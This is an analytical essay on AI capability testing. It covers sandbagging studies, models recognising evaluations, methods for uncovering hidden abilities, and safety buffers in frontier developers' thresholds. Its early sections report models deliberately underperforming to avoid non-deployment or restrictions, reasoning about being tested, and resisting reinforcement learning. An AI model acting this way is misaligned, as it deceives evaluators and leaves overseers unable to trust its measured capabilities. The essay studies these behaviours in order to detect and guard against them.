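*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical paper comparing research on AI scheming with the search for language in apes, describes two of the first demonstrations of deliberate underperformance. In one, researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model gave wrong answers to questions that it answered correctly under control instructions. In the other, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of the answers right. It scored lower than it did without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning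 that it needed to underperform.

The model in the mathematics experiment wasn't told to fail, so the result is more worrying than if it had been following an instruction. But the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat to it, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would have such a goal and recognize a threat to it without their help.

*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's underperformance depends on whether it believes that high scores will count against it. The researchers prompted Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, to act as a model that hides its goals from its developers, and gave it ordinary data-analysis questions. It never underperformed on the questions alone. When the researchers added a note that the test was a proxy for dangerous capabilities and that high scores would count as a sign that the model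 could sabotage research, it underperformed on 43% of the questions. Kimi questioned the note in its reasoning in about half of the attempts and then nearly always answered honestly, but when it accepted the note, it nearly always underperformed. After the researchers trained it on invented documents that supported the note, it underperformed on 96% of the questions.

Kimi was playing a role the researchers had written, so these figures don't predict what it would do unprompted. But they suggest that some models answer honestly partly because they doubt that the test matters. Future models may learn that it matters without invented documents, since AI companies publish policies under which high scores bring restrictions.

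There is much less evidence that models sandbag spontaneously. Haroen and colleagues also placed 13 open-weight reasoning models in simple tests where misbehaving would let the model avoid a threat, such as being decommissioned. None reliably behaved well just because it suspected that someone was watching, though the experiment measured misbehaviour rather than test scores. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 frontier systems. According to the law firm CMS in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the institute found that models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but had no evidence yet of models attempting it spontaneously. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company had found no sandbagging.

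These findings are less reassuring if a model can underperform without anyone noticing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that GPT-6 Astra could do so when pushed to. The developer of such a model can no longer argue that monitoring would have caught sandbagging, so it has to argue that the model has no inclination to sandbag, which is harder to establish.

### Models that recognise tests

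To underperform only in tests, a model would have to recognise them, and current models often can. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests (tests of whether a model misbehaves) and often identify their purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to tell test prompts from prompts typical of real use. Given one prompt of each kind, each model's best classifier picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

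Models increasingly mention tests in their reasoning too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

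A model can recognise a test without acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found little change in reasoning models' behaviour when the models say they are being tested. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 are less reassuring. The company had an investigator examine the model's internal activity in audit transcripts, and a judge scored how far awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge linked this awareness to a concrete choice or action in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

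These findings can both be true, because Knecht and colleagues looked at what models write and Anthropic looked at what goes on inside them. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that took more care because it recognised a test would count towards Anthropic's 43%, and so would a model that concealed something.

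A partial check is to exclude cases where a model mentions being tested and see whether the result changes. OpenAI did this when it replayed about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor overall, and 57% fewer in cases where neither model mentioned being tested. Stated awareness of testing therefore doesn't explain Astra's better record, though awareness that Astra left out of its reasoning still could.

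Capability testers could run the same check on scores, but their tests would be harder to disguise. OpenAI was able to use real coding tasks because its employees had done that work anyway, whereas few real users ask a model 300 virology questions in a row.

Some outside evaluators have declined to draw conclusions from tests that a model recognises. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions one that would not issue an alignment assessment of a model for this reason. Apollo did assess Astra, but warned that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. OpenAI suggests treating tests that prompt a model to reason about being tested much like contaminated ones. A developer that applied this advice to capability tests would give little weight to a low score from a model that mentions the test in half its answers, but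 would not discount a high score.

### Finding a model that holds back

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested detection methods in a blind game. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the red team prove that these two models still had the ability. A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had made them.

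The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models, and the only model it was confident should be deployed was one of the two sandbaggers. One of the honest models was a small Llama model that the red team had made look larger by adding layers that do nothing. The blue team gave a 95% probability that this model was sandbagging, partly because it expected better results. The rules encouraged extreme estimates, so its real suspicion was probably weaker. Still, an assessor who expects a new model to reach a threshold could easily mistake an honest near miss for sandbagging.

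In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question, written by a stronger model, and looked for a jump in the score. This exposed the sandbagger it had wanted to deploy, but the team ran out of time to try the method everywhere and finished with two correct verdicts out of five. Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that one example would have raised the other sandbagger's score by about 35 points on the hacking test where it held back, compared with 13 points for the password. The training sometimes improved honest models' scores too, in one case by 10 points on difficult science questions.

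Fine-tuning therefore removes sandbagging more reliably than it detects it. The difficulty of detection matters less for a threshold decision than it did in the game. If fine-tuning on one example raises a model above the cutoff, an attacker with access to the weights could fine-tune it the same way, whether the model had been holding back or only lacked practice.

Reinforcement learning, which Wallace and colleagues used to estimate the worst that gpt-oss could do, is a less dependable way to recover hidden ability because it has nothing to reward if the model never shows the ability in training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to resist reinforcement learning. On coding problems, the model passed about 20% of the checks when it saw signs of a safety evaluation and about 65% otherwise, and reinforcement learning failed to close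 the gap. Training on correct examples closed it within about 100 steps. On a biology test, ten steps of this training raised the model's accuracy from 80% to 98%.

Correct examples of a dangerous task are hard to find. If the threshold concerns a weapon that no expert has designed, nobody can or should write a correct answer. Jang and colleagues suggest using examples from easier tasks or weaker models, and they took their own coding examples from a smaller model. But Taylor and colleagues found that when a model held back on only one task, training it on other tasks didn't help.

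*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a possible way to recover abilities that a model deliberately hides. The method adjusts one feature of the model's internal activity to match its value when the model answers honestly. In eleven models trained to hide an ability, it recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between the honest and sandbagged scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. It recovered withheld hazardous knowledge even when the researchers calibrated it on grade-school science questions. However, prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produced sandbagging that involved a different internal feature, so testers may have to guess how the behaviour arose before they can undo it.

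All these methods work on models that researchers made to sandbag. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being made to.

Testers without access to a model's weights can look for signs of deliberate underperformance in its answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a check that neuropsychologists use on patients who may be faking an impairment. Someone who guesses at 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and 12 or fewer only about once in a thousand tries. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Small models told to underperform tended to favour certain positions in the list of options rather than avoid the correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B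 chose one of just two letters for 58% of its answers. Shuffling the options can expose this preference. Neither check is much use for a near-miss model, though, because a score just under a cutoff of 60% is far above chance.

Whether a model underperforms may also depend on the kind of task. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that prompts that made models more aware of being tested led them to underperform on language tasks. On coding tasks, the models wrote that they intended to fail but then produced correct code. This would make coding scores more trustworthy than answers to written biology questions, but training can overcome the difference, as it did in Jang and colleagues' model.

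Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that it would be very hard for a model to hide major sandbagging across many distinct tests with established baselines. That seems right for a model that scores 30 points below its ability on every test, but it is less convincing for one that deliberately drops three points on a single test, which may be enough to stay below a threshold.

### Developers that test weakly

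A dishonest developer could train a model to fool evaluators, and Taylor and colleagues' red team is a reasonable stand-in for such a developer. Volkswagen did something similar with software that recognised emissions tests. But an AI company has simpler ways to get a low score. It can allow the model fewer tokens, skip fine-tuning or stop testing as soon as it gets a convenient result, and still report truthfully what it did. A developer can make most of these choices without intending to deceive anyone, because a team working to a release date will make many of them anyway.

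Disputes over testing effort have mostly been about time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days and had done little testing of fine-tuned versions of its newest models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, argued that the public deserved to know if OpenAI wasn't keeping its commitment to such tests. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient.

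Astra's outside testers still had little time in 2026. Apollo had three days, and could read the model's reasoning at high volume on only two of them. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. AISI could not complete its agent-based tests of how well monitors could follow Astra. Taylor and colleagues' blue team had 48 person-hours per model and still got most of its verdicts wrong.

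OpenAI published these complaints in its own system card and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, even though that rating was against its own interests. The short testing periods are therefore evidence of haste, not of an attempt to keep scores low. Haste could still affect a finding that a model falls just below a threshold in the same way such an attempt would.

Outside testers help most when the developer controls neither their schedule nor their methods. They also need more access than a chat interface provides. Haroen and colleagues trained Kimi on synthetic documents, and they urge developers to let independent evaluators do the same with their models. A model that scores lower after training on documents that describe consequences for high scores shows a tendency to sandbag, though an unchanged score doesn't prove that the tendency is absent. Testers who depend on a developer for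 future access may still hesitate to publish an unwelcome result.

A less expensive option is for developers to disclose the staff hours and money they spent on elicitation and the methods they tried, along with the scores at different computing budgets that McFadyen and colleagues want published. Readers could then see whether the score was still rising when the developer stopped. Committing to a level of effort before seeing any results would also remove the temptation to stop at a convenient moment.

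Whistleblowers can report what developers' disclosures leave out. California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. The EU's AI Office also has a reporting tool. But the California act sets no minimum level of elicitation, so an employee who thinks the tests were weak may have no violation to report. If developers published figures on their elicitation, employees could report false statements. For example, an employee who knows that a company spent $50,000 on fine-tuning could report its claim to have spent $1 million.

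### What a "below" verdict is worth

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being over a threshold. Because of ordinary errors, the tests miss 10% of models over the threshold and wrongly flag 5% of models below it. A model that sandbags is always judged "below". The table shows how often a "below" verdict would be wrong.

| Chance that a model over the threshold sandbags | "Below" verdict wrong | "Below" verdict wrong if the tests missed no crossings except through sandbagging |
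|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 12.6% | 11.6% |

If a missed crossing is nineteen times as harmful as a false alarm, the tolerable chance of a missed crossing is 5%, and a 10% chance of sandbagging alone brings the risk close to that limit. If the chance of sandbagging is 50%, even tests with no ordinary errors would barely help. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this chance. The lack of spontaneous cases suggests that it is low for current models, but that evidence gets weaker as models become better at hiding what they do.

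A wider safety buffer helps only if models withhold a small amount of their performance and that amount doesn't depend on the buffer. A buffer of 15 points would have covered the 13 points that one of Taylor and colleagues' models withheld. Jang and colleagues' models withheld 18 points in biology and about 45 in coding, and a 45-point buffer would include many harmless models. A model that holds back to avoid safeguards could also respond to a wider buffer by withholding more, and a developer that wants a low score could respond by testing less.

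OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging as a research category, meaning a possible danger that the company studies but has not yet set thresholds for. If a model has the ability and inclination to sandbag, OpenAI proposes either to find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it. OpenAI gets such a bound in its biology tests by counting refusals as correct. But sandbagged answers look like ordinary mistakes, and counting every mistake as correct would put every model over every cutoff.

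The best-supported elicitation method is to fine-tune the model on correct examples of the tested task before scoring it. A model that still scores below the cutoff probably lacks the ability, particularly if outside testers did the training and got the same result. The remaining error is closer to ordinary noise, which a buffer can cover.

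## Safety buffers: how far below the line action should begin

Fine-tuning a model before scoring it makes the score more trustworthy, but some error always remains. A developer can allow for that error with a safety buffer, by acting when the score is still somewhat below the cutoff. Measurement scientists have a standard method for deciding how large the buffer should be. They developed it for uses such as speed radars and water samples, where an inspector must judge from an imperfect reading whether something is over a limit.

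### Guard bands in measurement science

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), defines two limits. The tolerance limit is the highest value the rules permit. The acceptance limit is the highest reading at which an inspector will pass an item. The interval between them is called the guard band.

One requirement in the guide limits mercury in a sample of industrial waste water to 10 nanograms per litre. Suppose the inspector's method has a standard error of 0.5 nanograms. If the inspector passes every sample that measures 10 or less, a sample that measures exactly 10 has an even chance of being over the limit. A common rule makes the guard band two standard errors wide, so the inspector passes only samples that measure 9 or less. A sample that measures 9 has a 2.3% chance of being over the limit, and samples with lower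 readings have a smaller chance.

In another of the guide's examples, traffic police put the guard band on the other side, above the limit. The speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard error of 2%, so police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. This protects drivers from false accusations, whereas the water inspector's guard band protects the public from bad samples. OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of getting it wrong.

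A developer follows the speeding rule if it adds safeguards only after clear proof of danger, and the waste-water rule if it adds them unless there is clear proof of safety. The waste-water rule makes more sense if failing to notice that a system has crossed the threshold would do much more damage than a false alarm.

The method needs some adjustment for AI. The guide assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic error it knows about, but capability tests have a large one, the elicitation gap, which always makes the score too low. A guard band around the raw score would therefore be in the wrong place. The guide also assumes that the property has essentially one true value, whereas a model's best score depends on which attacker the testers have in mind.

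### Three parts of a buffer for AI

A buffer for a capability test has to cover the random error in the score, the elicitation gap, and any growth in ability before the next test. For a model still in training, growth comes mostly from further training. For a finished model, it comes from cheaper computing and from techniques that users discover. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the buffer is

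B = g + r + z × √(s² + u² + v²)

Here g is the expected elicitation gap, r is the expected growth, and s is the standard error of the score. The uncertainties in g and r are u and v, respectively. The multiplier z depends on how cautious the developer wants to be. The two expected shifts count in full because they always act in the same direction, while the random errors partly cancel out.

Developers can estimate g and u from their own records. Suppose a company retests six older models with better methods and finds that they score 3, 5, 7, 8, 11 and 14 points higher than at release. The average gap is 8 points and the standard deviation is 4, so the company might expect a gap of 8 points, give or take 4, for its next model.

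### A worked example

A model scores 50% on a test with 200 tasks, and the cutoff is 60%. The standard error is 3.5 points, and the testers expect an elicitation gap of 8 points, give or take 4. This example does not yet account for growth.

The testers' best guess is that a capable attacker could get a score of 58 out of the model. The combined uncertainty is √(3.5² + 4²), or 5.3 points. The cutoff is 2 points above the best guess, which is 0.38 of that uncertainty. About 35% of the area under a bell curve lies beyond that point, so a model that appears to be ten points below the cutoff has roughly a one-in-three chance of being above it.

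Whether that chance justifies safeguards depends on two costs. Let C be the cost of the safeguards and L the loss to expect if a model above the threshold goes without them. If p is the chance that the model is above, leaving it unguarded has an expected cost of p × L. Safeguards are worth their cost when

p > C/L.

If the loss would be ten times the cost of the safeguards, C/L is 0.1, and the developer should act once the chance exceeds 10%. The model in the example is at 35%, so it needs safeguards. The chance falls to 10% when the best guess is about 53, which is below the cutoff by 1.28 times the uncertainty. Subtracting the 8-point gap from 53 gives 45, so action should start near a test score of 45%, which leaves a buffer of about 15 points.

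This rule agrees with the earlier one, which was based on the relative harm of a missed crossing and a false alarm. The harm from a false alarm is C, and the harm from a missed crossing is L minus the C that the developer saved. If a missed crossing is nineteen times as harmful as a false alarm, L is twenty times C, and the developer should act when the probability of a crossing reaches 5%. In the example, that would make the buffer about 17 points.

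The rule also assumes that the safeguards prevent the whole loss. If they prevent only half of it, they are worth using only when the chance is above 20%, and the buffer shrinks to between 12 and 13 points. Even with the smaller buffer, the developer has to deal with the other half of the risk, perhaps by restricting access or delaying the release.

### How the buffer changes with the inputs

Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

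| Input changed | Chance that a model scoring 50% is above | Score at which action starts | Buffer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 45 | 15 |
| 800 tasks instead of 200 | 32% | 46 | 14 |
| 50 tasks instead of 200 | 40% | 42 | 18 |
| Cutoff itself uncertain by 4 points | 38% | 43 | 17 |
| Expected gap of 4 points, give or take 4 | 13% | 49 | 11 |
| Expected gap of 8 points, give or take 8 | 41% | 41 | 19 |
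| Growth of 3 points, give or take 2 | 57% | 42 | 18 |
| C/L of 0.5 | 35% | 52 | 8 |
| C/L of 0.01 | 35% | 40 | 20 |

Making the test four times as long narrows the buffer by only about a point, because most of the uncertainty comes from the elicitation gap. Better elicitation narrows the buffer more, because it lets testers measure the model's capability more precisely. It doesn't bring the model any closer to being safe, since the score rises as the gap closes.

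All these figures are based on the test alone. If the developer had good reason beforehand to expect a best score of 50, give or take 5, perhaps from the trend in earlier models, combining that forecast with the test result would cut the chance from 35% to about 4%. A forecast of 65 would raise it. Forecasts are legitimate evidence, but a developer could easily choose one that gives the answer it wants, so it should write the forecast down before it sees the score.

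### Why the loss is the hardest input

Testers can calculate the standard error and measure past elicitation gaps, and a developer can estimate what its safeguards cost. L is harder to estimate because someone has to judge how many attackers would use the model, how many would succeed only because of it, and how much damage they would do, mostly for kinds of attack that have never happened.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an attempt to estimate harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the company drew on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement. It calls the resulting estimates "highly uncertain" but says they can be used to decide which scenarios to prioritise. More historical data exists for cyberattacks. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and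 asked one or two experts about each, to estimate what each phase cost the attackers and how much of it AI could automate. For automated AI research, Google has no historical data and doesn't try to quantify the harm.

Other companies have not solved this problem either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the policies use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

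The buffer is not very sensitive to errors in L. In the example, a loss ten times as large lowers the starting point by less than six points, because a bell curve has thin tails. But this assumes the testers know the spread of the elicitation gap, which they estimated from only six past models. OIML uses a distribution with fatter tails for a laboratory that estimated its error from ten samples. The same correction for six models would widen the buffer by about a point when C/L is 0.1, but from 20 points to about 27 when C/L is 0.01. The larger the possible loss, the more the buffer depends on rare, large gaps, on which the developer has the least data.

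L also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose the loss to society is ten times the cost of the safeguards, but the company would bear only a twentieth of that loss, through lawsuits and lost customers. The safeguards would then cost the company twice as much as the loss would, so if it considered only its own interests, it would never act, even if the harm were certain. This is a good reason for a regulator or another outside body to set L, even if the company makes all the other estimates.

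### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic made the clearest attempt to put a number on a buffer in its first policy, of September 2023. It aimed to design tests that would flag a model at about a sixth of the effective compute needed to make it dangerous. It also promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training.

The sixfold buffer and the fourfold testing interval were meant to work together. If T is the dangerous amount of effective compute, the tests trip at T/6. A model tested just below that point passes, and its next test comes after a fourfold increase at the latest, at two-thirds of T. Its effective compute can still grow by half before reaching T, so training can continue during the tests. If a training run takes 90 days to reach two-thirds of T and effective compute keeps rising at a steady rate, the testers have another 45 days. If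 effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year across the field, a sixfold buffer equals eight or nine months of progress.

The policy also set out what Anthropic would do when a model triggered a test. If the stronger protections for the model's weights were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they weren't, it would pause and investigate. If the model proved to be close to the dangerous level, training would have to wait for the protections. If the test turned out to have been too cautious, with a buffer of more than sixfold, and the model was far from that level, Anthropic would write a new test and amend the policy before it resumed training. If the company discovered that it had underestimated a model already on sale, it would stop offering the model to new customers, but the buffer was supposed to mean that in most cases it would not have to withdraw the model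 from existing ones.

The weakness was in the conversion from compute to scores. In the tests for autonomous abilities, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it set off the alarm if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic chose 50% as a conservative figure to put the buffer into practice. The ten tries made the alarm more sensitive than it sounds, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts would pass about half the tasks. But Anthropic couldn't know that this score corresponded to a sixth of the dangerous amount of compute without knowing how scores rise with compute in models that didn't exist yet.

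Anthropic removed the numerical buffer from its policy in October 2024. In the current policy's changelog, it explains that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer needed, though it still called this an aspirational goal. It instead required informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect test results, and a positive case that the model was far enough from the threshold.

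That reason was honest, and false precision can itself do harm, but the change also made the policy harder to enforce. An outsider could have asked Anthropic to show that its buffer was sixfold, and the policy specified what had to happen if it wasn't. Outsiders can't check "far enough" in the same way. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some of their commitments over time without a clear justification. They ask for changelogs so that outsiders can tell a weakened promise from a sensible update. Anthropic did publish one, which lets outsiders criticize its reasoning. It could have kept a figure, labelled it as rough, and revised it as evidence came in.

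### Google's alert thresholds

Google sets its alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels to catch a model that might reach one before the next full assessment, so the gap mainly allows for growth in capability. An alert can be based on test scores, expert opinion and other information. When Google judges whether a model may already have reached a critical level, it applies a separate safety margin for errors in the tests and in its understanding of the threat.

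When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards. Under the September 2025 version of the framework, Google could respond with additional assessments if the model was still quite distant from the critical level. Under the April 2026 version, Google can instead update the alert threshold if the model is distant and Google considers its risk acceptable.

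The new option has a legitimate use, because an alert that every new model sets off no longer helps much in identifying which models are close to the critical level. But the option also lets Google silence an alert that keeps going off. The framework gives no number for the distance between the two thresholds and doesn't commit Google to announcing when an alert threshold moves. Google can also make the threshold more cautious, and says it may do so, or test more often, if progress becomes too fast for the existing buffer.

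Google's cybersecurity alert had gone off repeatedly before the new option existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both triggered it in 2025, but Google concluded that neither had reached the critical level. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's original set, compared with 6 for the 2.5 models. By then Google had commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. Google judged it to be above the alert threshold but below the critical level, and kept its cyber safeguards in place. Google reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, even though that model had stronger cyber abilities than Gemini 3 Pro, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which quotes Google's document.

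So four models in a row set off an alarm that is supposed to mean the critical level may be close. This doesn't prove that the alarm was too sensitive. Google used it well with Gemini 3 Pro, because the harder challenges provided information that the old ones no longer could. That information is not very precise, though, since a model that can solve up to about a fifth of such challenges could plausibly score 0 out of 13.

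Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the biological and chemical alert threshold in August 2025. Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but further analysis convinced the company that it had not. Google then revised its framework to focus on expected real-world harm rather than capability alone. Gemini 3 Pro fell below the alert threshold because of this change in method, even though it scored higher than Deep Think on a set of laboratory biology questions, especially those about cloning, and showed no significant change on virology troubleshooting.

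The new method may well be better. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices, which provide more direct evidence about harm than written questions do. It kept the safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, so the change had little practical effect at the time. But readers of the report can't tell how Deep Think would have scored under the new method, or Gemini 3 Pro under the old one. Publishing results from both methods for one generation of models whenever an alert threshold changes would solve that problem.

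### The margin in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to include a safety margin, appropriate to the risk, when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment such as poor elicitation, and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. The first two match the growth, elicitation and test error in the formula above. The third applies to models that already have safeguards, and a buffer based only on test scores would miss this risk.

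The Code also suggests considering how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. This is probably its most useful suggestion, because developers need this evidence to estimate g and u. A company that has never retested an old model with new methods has no record of how accurate its earlier assessments were.

The Code gives no figure, so each signatory chooses its own margin and has to justify it. A 5-point margin might satisfy the wording as well as a 15-point one. The AI Office could ask signatories to state the assumptions behind their margins, including the size of the elicitation gap and how much risk of a missed crossing they accept. It could then compare these assumptions across companies, even without setting a common margin.

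### A lower threshold under another name

If a developer sets a buffer once and never changes it, the buffer has the same problem as a lower threshold, because a model scoring 44 becomes the new near miss.

A buffer based on uncertainty, by contrast, shrinks as the evidence improves. In the example, halving the uncertainty about the elicitation gap moves the starting point from 45 to 47 without changing what the developer considers dangerous. This kind of buffer also starts the duties where the decision to apply safeguards matters least. With a cutoff of 60 and no buffer, a model that scores 59 has no safeguards, even though it has a roughly 90% chance of being above the threshold. At 45, the expected loss from leaving the safeguards off is about equal to the loss from applying them, so a developer loses little if it wrongly treats a model at 44 differently from one at 46.

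A buffer is harder to defend when it is hidden. Some cutoffs already contain one, as when OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers or when Anthropic set its warning level at half the tasks. Adding another 15-point buffer might count the same uncertainty twice. In measurement science, inspectors must follow a documented decision rule for how to allow for uncertainty. AI developers could similarly publish the threshold, the cutoff and the buffer separately, with the reason for each.

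### Buffers as guesswork

Anthropic's experience supports the objection that nobody knows how large a buffer should be. But setting the buffer at zero is also a guess, and usually a worse one. In the worked example, a developer that waits for a score of 60 acts only when the chance of being above the threshold has reached 93%. Waiting that long is right only if the burden of the safeguards is 93% as large as the loss they prevent, which few people would argue is true for a biological weapon.

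Anyone can run the calculation backwards like this, from a buffer to the loss it implies. In the same example, a buffer of 8 points implies that the loss is twice the cost of the safeguards, a buffer of 15 about ten times, and a buffer of 20 about eighty times. A company that can't estimate L directly could still publish the value its buffer implies and see whether outsiders find it reasonable. That value would depend on the estimated elicitation gap, but it would give people a specific number to debate.

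### The cost to harmless models

A wider buffer puts safeguards on more models that don't need them. If models' scores were spread evenly between 45 and 60, about half of those in the 15-point buffer would really be above the threshold. Widening the buffer to 20 points would add models that score between 40 and 45, and only about 1 in 24 of these would really be above it. Safeguarding all 24 may still be worthwhile if the loss from missing that one is a hundred times the cost of safeguarding a model, but not if it is ten times.

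Applying safeguards too early also does more harm in some domains than in others, so a single buffer for all of them makes little sense. OpenAI's safeguards, for example, can block far more legitimate work in cybersecurity than in biology. The case for a wide buffer is therefore stronger in biology, unless the possible losses in cybersecurity are large enough to outweigh this difference. With an open model, acting too early and acting too late both do more harm. The developer's main safeguard is to withhold the weights, which defeats the purpose of an open release, but if it releases a model without noticing that it has crossed the threshold, it can't take the weights back.

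Developers can reduce the burden by starting with a less expensive response, such as more testing. If another round of tests costs a tenth as much as the safeguards and would reliably detect a model that has crossed the threshold, the same rule would start the testing at a score of about 40 and the safeguards at 45. Most harmless models between the two scores would then face only a few extra days of tests.

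A buffer can also reward careful testing if its size depends on how hard the developer tried to get a high score from the model. Suppose a skilled attacker could get a score of 51. A developer that skips fine-tuning might get 36, and should then assume that an attacker could score much higher, say by 15 points, give or take 7. With 200 tasks and a C/L of 0.1, action starts at 35, so the model needs safeguards. A developer that tests thoroughly might get 48 and could justify assuming a gap of 3 points, give or take 2. Action would then start at 52, so the model would not need safeguards. Under a fixed cutoff or a fixed buffer, the careless developer could face lighter duties because its score is lower.

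## Treating a model as over the line when that cannot be ruled out

A safety buffer depends on figures that developers often lack, such as the size of the elicitation gap. Anthropic and OpenAI have used a simpler rule for several models close to a threshold. If the company can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, it applies the safeguards for that threshold.

### The burden of proof

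A developer that follows the "cannot rule out" rule adds safeguards unless it has evidence that a model is safe. The alternative is to add them only after finding evidence of danger. Both approaches lead to the same decision for a plainly weak or plainly dangerous model, but they differ when the evidence shows neither safety nor danger. Anthropic asked for evidence of safety in its May 2025 policy, which reserved the lighter safeguards for models well below the thresholds.

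The two approaches also need different tests. In the system card for its Claude 4 models, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. If a model fails a rule-out test, the company can be confident that it is below the threshold. Rule-in tests have a higher bar and usually involve trials with people, so they are much harder to run. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests. A model can therefore pass all the rule-out tests long before anyone has finished a rule-in test, and until then nobody can say which side of the threshold it is on.

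A developer can rule out a crossing without being certain. In the worked example for buffers, the developer could leave the safeguards off if the chance of a crossing was below 10%. In the decisions that follow, Anthropic and OpenAI used words rather than percentages, so outsiders have to work out how much doubt was enough to treat a model as over the line.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under ASL-2, the company trained models to refuse dangerous requests and protected their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added classifiers that block a narrow range of help with biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls against sophisticated criminal or terrorist groups, such as requiring two people to authorise any access to the weights. A model reached the ASL-3 threshold for weapons if it could significantly help people with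 basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

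| Group | Average score | Uplift over the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic considered it close enough that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3. Sonnet 4's was clearly below 2.8 times.

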